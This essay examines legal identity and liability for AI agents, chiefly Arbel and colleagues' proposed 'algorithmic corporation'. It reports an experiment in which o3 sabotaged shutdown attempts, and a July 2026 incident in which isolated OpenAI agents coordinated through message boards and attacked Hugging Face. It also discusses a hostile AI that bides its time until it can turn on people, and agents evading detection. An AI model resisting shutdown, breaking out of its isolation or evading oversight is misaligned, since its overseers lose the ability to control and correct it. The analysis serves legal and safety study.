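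A penalty works only if it reaches the right unit. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Betty commits the offences, and the penalties are large enough to deter anyone who cares about them. The table compares what Betty does if she cares only about herself with what she does if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants.

| Whom the court punishes | Betty cares only about herself | Either twin's success satisfies both |
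|---|---|---|
| Anna | Betty continues | Betty continues |
| Betty | Betty stops | Betty continues |
| Both | Betty stops | Betty stops |

The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second. For AI, the right unit might be a model, a single conversation, a set of copies or a mixed group from several companies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the computer held their only copy. This is some evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether other copies will survive.

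### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and be listed on a public register, but AI agents would run it.

An A-corp would act through digital keys. The AI manager with the main key could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to read network settings or to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank or supplier could check a permission against the register before dealing with the agent. Any act under a valid permission would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not avoid responsibility by blaming a disobedient subordinate. Investigators could trace the permissions back to the main key and the owners.

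An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do, but courts could make them pay more if they had given it too little money or used it to hide fraud. Some people would prefer to stay anonymous, so Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for public dealings, and require businesses to check their credentials.

Thin identity follows from the register. Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone working out what the agents want. An AI manager needs the A-corp's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share those goals. Suppose a manager wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model wants one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the other copy compare taxi prices but not spend money. If the manager misjudges another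 agent and gives it too much power, the two may use up the A-corp's resources pursuing different goals. Badly organised A-corps would therefore fail, leaving the coherent ones.

### Would A-corps become coherent agents?

The argument from incentives is plausible for an agent that already has stable, long-term goals and understands what others want. Arbel and colleagues admit that AI agents may know neither their own goals nor each other's, and they rely on market selection to correct the resulting mistakes.

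But markets select for survival, and coherence only sometimes helps a company survive. Many ordinary companies last for decades with departments that work against each other, because they have a patent, loyal customers or equally disorganised competitors. An A-corp could survive in the same way, and it could also act coherently to avoid detection.

Limited liability weakens the pressure further. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million in assets can save $100,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the shortcut is bad for society. But the A-corp can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, plus whatever its future is worth to its managers. A coherent agent would take the shortcut even if it were better organised internally. Requiring more capital or insurance would help, and Arbel and colleagues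 are open to extending the owners' liability if limited liability works badly.

The owners may also undermine the incentive, because they can take the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it if the AI manager's goals differ from theirs. Arbel and colleagues mention this problem and suggest that owners might prefer to let a productive manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, the manager has less reason to protect property it may never be able to use.

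The proposal suits contracts better than network break-ins. For legal purposes, an A-corp acts only when somebody uses its certificate. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks valid credentials, but an agent that entered a network with a stolen password would have no reason to present a certificate. Arbel and colleagues recognise that deceptive agents and accidents between strangers require legal mandates, which could make it harder for unregistered agents to buy computing power. Investigators would still have to connect an uncertified attack to an A-corp by other means.

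Arbel and colleagues reply to the objection that they treat AI agents as people by saying that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour, which is fair. Another objection is that an A-corp could help a hostile AI that behaves well only until it is rich enough to turn on people. They answer that an A-corp's assets are visible and can be legally confiscated, that a legal way to pursue its goals makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to protect the system they trade in. These answers are persuasive if the courts can still overpower the AI, but the objection is about an AI that has become too powerful for them.

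The remaining objection is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will otherwise go to a few companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and limit what they do. They also promise replies to worries about dysfunction inside A-corps and criminals who switch between identities, but their section on objections discusses neither. These two worries bear most directly on whether the A-corp would really be one lasting agent.

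So far the claim about coherence rests on economic reasoning and a comparison with human companies. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can change legal incentives and see how language models respond. The simulation can show that models react to penalties, but not that groups of them would organise themselves around one goal.

### Thick identity and the causal criterion

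Thick identity and the causal criterion both leave consciousness aside and look for a group that behaves as if it had coherent goals. They differ mainly in how they treat the group's boundary. The causal criterion tests whether one agent could stand in for a group that somebody has already picked out. The A-corp starts with a legal boundary, then relies on incentives to make the group inside it behave as one agent.

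The two would therefore work well together. Researchers could simulate A-corps, let them trade for many rounds and measure how well a one-agent model predicts each one's response to new taxes, rivals or rules. If Arbel and colleagues are right, the prediction error should fall as badly organised A-corps disappear, and fall less in a control group whose members share a budget but have no power to limit each other's permissions.

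The twins example also suggests which interventions a legal test should include. Each row of the table changes whom the court punishes, and Betty's responses show whether the law is dealing with one agent or two. Without such changes in punishment, the causal criterion can mislead. For example, it counts the two agents who sat separate exams as one. Suppose an examiner deducts marks from the first examinee whenever the second cheats. A single agent that wanted the highest combined mark would stop the cheating if the deduction were large enough. A second examinee who cares only about his own mark would carry on, so the two count as separate agents for the purpose of deterrence.

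The law may sometimes have good reasons to ignore the result of the causal test. If a group passes the test but owns nothing, a fine would achieve nothing, and the victim needs a human or a company to pay. A company can owe damages even if its departments are too divided to count as one agent. Legal personhood is a status that the law confers. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* points out that a newborn baby has it without being able to sign a contract.

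### After the July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face should have been an easy case for thin identity, because OpenAI had launched all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, meaning that one organisation controls every agent and can act on the whole system. The records were also unusually good, although OpenAI did not use them in time to stop the attack.

Even so, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* noted in August 2026 that nobody had attributed the agents' unauthorised acts to anyone in particular, including the company and the developers who set up the tests. It said the same of similar incidents at Anthropic. This is one scholar's remark, not a survey of legal proceedings, and investigators or courts may still reach a different conclusion.

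Deciding what the owner did wrong seems harder than finding the owner. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, and no law clearly allows a court to treat what the agents were trying to do as the company's intention. A claim that OpenAI was careless would avoid this problem, but it would depend on whether the company should have foreseen that its agents could reach each other and the internet. The second message board would have been much easier to foresee if anyone at OpenAI understood what the earlier one was for when the company erased it on 6 July.

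Nobody can usefully punish the agents themselves. OpenAI has deactivated the main model, which may protect the public but cannot deter agents whose runs had already ended. The agents' computing budgets came with their tasks and were not savings that a court could seize. If each run had belonged to an A-corp with something to lose, a manager might have had a reason to keep the run out of the attack, though the break-in itself would have carried no certificate.

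Existing statutes address only part of the problem. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model will evade human control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the system consists of millions of copies and subordinate agents. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves by software, and these could be a model for A-corps, but Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving some robots the legal status of "electronic persons". None of these measures makes an unregistered group of AI agents answerable for what it does as a group.

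Older legal rules may fill part of the gap. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the bill among themselves. If agents from three companies together damaged a hospital's records, and a court found all three companies at fault, the hospital would not have to prove which agent did what. The companies could settle their shares later, for instance by using Shapley values. This works in what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where known organisations share a platform under agreed rules. On the open internet, where an agent's owner may be impossible to find, the hospital might have nobody to sue.
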